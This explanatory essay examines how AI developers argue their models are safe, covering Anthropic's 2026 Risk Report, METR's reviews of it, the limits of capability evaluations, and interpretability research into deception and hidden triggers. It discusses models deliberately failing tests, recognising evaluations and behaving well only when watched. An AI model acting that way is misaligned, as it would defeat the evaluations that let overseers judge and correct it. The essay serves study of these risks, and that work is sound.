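Developers already argue in writing that their systems are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to mid-July, including Claude Mythos 5. It rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" in the previous report. It first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skill to do harm without being noticed. It then argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several milder kinds.

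METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They believed this mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because they trusted Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

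This argument is sensible for a weak model, because a system's motives matter much less if it can't carry out a harmful plan. But the argument stops holding as models become more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims, a 1% chance that it could carry them out and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is 1 in 2,000. If a later model could certainly carry them out and nothing else changed, the risk would be 1 in 20.

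It is also getting harder to establish the limits of what AI models can do. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, they were too easy to put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices on an open-ended task. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

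The claim that a model can't do something is universal, because it covers every prompt, tool and strategy that might let the model succeed. Passing a test can show that a model has an ability, but failing is only evidence that it lacks the ability, and weaker evidence if the model may be failing on purpose. Anthropic lists several limitations of its argument, including that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that capabilities may jump suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

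For stronger models, then, most of the evidence will have to come from their aims and from the safeguards around them. Studying a model's internals could in principle supply some of it. For example, two models may behave identically in every test, one because it has no harmful aims and the other because it has recognised the tests. Examining the computations behind their answers might reveal the difference.

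Researchers have used model internals to look for deception and hidden triggers, but Dunbar and Aaronson note that without a better theory it is hard to be confident that such tools are reliable. A detector that works on models researchers deliberately made deceptive may miss deception that arises in some other way. The Alignment Research Center would like a method that detects when a model produces a good output for the wrong reasons, which could expose a model that behaves well only because it is being tested. Nobody has yet formulated this goal as a precise conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold.

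Such methods would also need access that outsiders rarely have. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and didn't examine the models' weights or training. Anthropic has since agreed to give some evaluators much closer access.
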